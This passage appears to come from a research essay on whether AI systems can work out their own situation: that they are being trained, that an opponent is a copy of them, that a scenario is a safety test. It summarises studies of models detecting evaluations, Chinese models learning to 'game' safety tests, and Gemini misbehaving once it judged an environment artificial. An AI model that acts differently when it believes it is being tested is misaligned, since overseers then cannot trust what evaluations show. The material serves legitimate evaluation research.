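*The Reasoning Trap*, a position paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to think that the agent would discover a lot. Rules of inference are the same for every subject, so training that improves a system's reasoning about the outside world should also improve its reasoning about itself. They present this as a theorem: if a system has some premises about itself, better reasoning never lowers its situational awareness, and a large enough improvement raises it.

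The theorem depends heavily on its condition. Sahoo and colleagues consider it well established that leading language models have premises about themselves. But a reasoner that knows only games and proofs might have no premises about itself beyond "I moved first" or "I lost the last game", and even with flawless logic it could not deduce from those that a laboratory trained it. A system also might not apply a rule of inference to every subject, even if the rule is valid for every subject.

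In one of Sahoo and colleagues' examples, a model reasons that systems trained on human feedback produce the kind of output people prefer, that it produces such output, and that it was therefore probably trained on human feedback. They call this *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer B from "if A, then B" and A. But the model infers A from B. That can be a reasonable guess at the best explanation, but only if the model knows enough about other possible explanations to reject them.

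The reasoner would have more to work with in mathematics than AlphaZero has in Go. Mathematics includes the theory of computation, so the reasoner could have precise concepts of a program and of a procedure that adjusts numbers to reduce an error. If it remembered earlier sessions, it might notice that its opponents were exactly as strong as it was at a hundred unrelated games. That would suggest that they were copies of it, although a system that pairs players of equal strength, as chess websites do, would also explain it. The reasoner might also notice that its problems got harder as it improved and that nearly all had tidy answers, which would suggest that something was selecting them.

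Training could even reward it for pursuing this thought. A reasoner could find proofs faster if it had a model of whoever chose its problems, which would make the information that Kumar and Garrabrant find in abstract puzzles worth extracting. Similarly, a student who cannot solve an exam question may guess that the answer is a whole number because examiners like whole numbers.

The reasoner might therefore come to suspect that it is a program and that something is improving it. It would find it much harder to infer that people exist, because its only evidence of them would be the kinds of problems they chose. If this is right, confining a system to games and mathematics might hide human beings from it better than it hides the fact that the system is being trained.

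A language model doesn't need this chain of reasoning. It already has the concepts from its training text, and developers usually train it on conversations in which an assistant calls itself an AI. One could try to keep a model from learning that it is an AI by using only text written before 2000 and teaching it that it was human. But a model that was good enough at reasoning might still work out the truth, so stronger models might need earlier cutoffs.

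A language model often discovers these facts in the opposite order from the chain. It can already describe itself as an AI when it plays its first game, but it has yet to discover that its opponent runs the same weights.

### Each kind of knowledge without the other

Recognizing a copy and knowing that one is an AI can therefore come apart in either direction:

| | Does not know it is an AI | Knows it is an AI |
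|---|---|---|
| **Does not recognize its copy** | AlphaZero | A language model that plays a copy its prompt doesn't identify |
| **Recognizes its copy** | A player like the fictional GamerFriend | A language model that passes the test with a new rule |

GamerFriend could think "whatever decides my moves also decides theirs", which does not mention computers. No experiment described here has found a real system like this, so the example shows only that such a system is possible.

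There is better evidence for the opposite case. In the public goods game, several models played differently when the prompt identified the other players as the same model, so they apparently had not worked this out from play. The same models had no trouble discussing AI players. The bottom right cell is still hypothetical because none of the studies described so far gave language models the test with a new rule.

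### What current models know about their situation

Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges, which test what a language model knows about its own circumstances, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind uses these challenges to help check whether its models could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The company argues that a model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to do this.

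Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. From their names, "max tokens", "context size mod" and "oversight frequency" seem to concern a model's limits and how often somebody checks its work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also reports that the model's results on other challenges were inconsistent, which kept it below the company's alert threshold. Google DeepMind has since made stealth and situational awareness a tracked capability in its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

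Other studies test whether models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge transcripts of both kinds, with evaluations from 13 benchmarks. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the evaluation more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model could be good at sorting transcripts without recognizing when its own conversation is an evaluation, much as OracleBot knows about OracleBot without knowing that it *is* OracleBot.

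A similar doubt applies to part of *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 18 models, most of them from 2025, with 36 people. The median model did better than the people on only one of the 13 abilities compared, judging whether a text came from an evaluation, deployment or another stage of a model's lifecycle. People can answer these questions too, so a model could score well without knowing that it is a model.

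Another group of questions in *AwarenessBench* is more directly about the model. In one, the model chooses whether it would be more practical for it to persuade someone by replying thoughtfully to their messages or by relying on its charm, wit and beauty. The models scored on average 62 percent above chance on these questions. A model could still answer such a question correctly if it knew what language models in general can do and that "you" referred to one.

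Models also write about their own situation during tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

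A model can correctly say that its environment is artificial and still misunderstand why it was built. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes how Gemini sometimes noticed that its environment was artificial and misbehaved anyway. In its reasoning, it often took the environment for a hacking puzzle that called for unconventional methods, or for a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. It did not realize that the environment had been built to see how it would behave. An agent in self-play could similarly infer that its games had a designer but be wrong about what the designer wanted.

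Researchers disagree about how much this proves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, calls the findings on situational awareness conflicted and gives the verdict "weakly implausible". A model that recognizes a public benchmark may have memorized it, and a model that describes its own behavior may be repeating a kind of answer it learned in training. However, the six studies the review discusses on situational awareness date from 2024 and 2025, before Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. Google DeepMind's challenges are also harder to pass by memory alone if a model has to find out facts about its current setup.

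### When "I am an AI" counts as evidence

Asking a language model whether it is an AI is the simplest way to test whether it knows, but a correct answer may show only that its developers trained it to answer that way. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces where such answers come from by following two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, through training and counting how often certain phrases appear in their training data.

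The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's pretraining text of 383 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection close to OLMo's pretraining text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations that developers later used to turn OLMo into an assistant.

The models' behavior changed accordingly. After pretraining alone, OLMo often wrote about chatbots but seldom claimed to be one. For every 100 of its texts that mentioned an AI in the third person, about 6 had a speaker who claimed to be an AI. In the finished assistant, the ratio was 195 to 100. Across all of pretraining, 74 percent of such claims came when the prompt asked for a story about a chatbot. Šekrst concludes that the model learned to speak in the first person as an AI from the example conversations, not from the four trillion tokens of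 pretraining.

This fits both Byrnes's argument about third-person facts and the reply that training can create the missing first-person connection. But the connection in OLMo was unreliable. When the finished assistant had to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life, with river walks and morning birdsong, in 24 of 25 attempts. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks the assistant's turn, the share of its texts that referred to the writer as an AI dropped from 33.8 to 5.2 percent.

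Šekrst proposes three conditions that a model's report about its inner states must meet to count as evidence. The report should stay the same when someone rewords the question, even if the new wording presupposes the opposite answer. The word "I" should refer to the system that produces the report. Finally, either no stage of training should have made the report's wording the model's default, or the report should demonstrably depend on an internal state that researchers can identify by other means.

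OLMo's statements about consciousness fail this standard. The assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Šekrst points out that the denials are no better evidence than the claims, because training produced both. The largest model in the study has 1.4 billion weights, so the results do not settle how assistants with many more weights behave. Lindsey's experiments with inserted concepts come closer to meeting the condition on internal states, but not reliably.

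The standard needs some adjustment for the statement "I am an AI". A model's developers already know this, but the statement might show whether the model knows it too, in a form that guides its behavior. Researchers could look for an internal state that makes the model take account of its limits as an AI, for example when it chooses between plans, and then change that state. If the model's plans and its description of itself both changed, the statement would be more than a learned phrase. The experiments that altered the mark on a model's own messages used this approach to study authorship.

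"I am playing against myself" has two advantages over "I am an AI" as a report. Developers have less reason to train a model to produce it, so an unprompted report is less likely to be a stock phrase. An experimenter can also change whether it is true by replacing the copy with a different model of equal strength during a series of games, without changing the instructions. If the model kept reporting that it was playing against itself, however differently the new opponent played, the report would not be based on the opponent.
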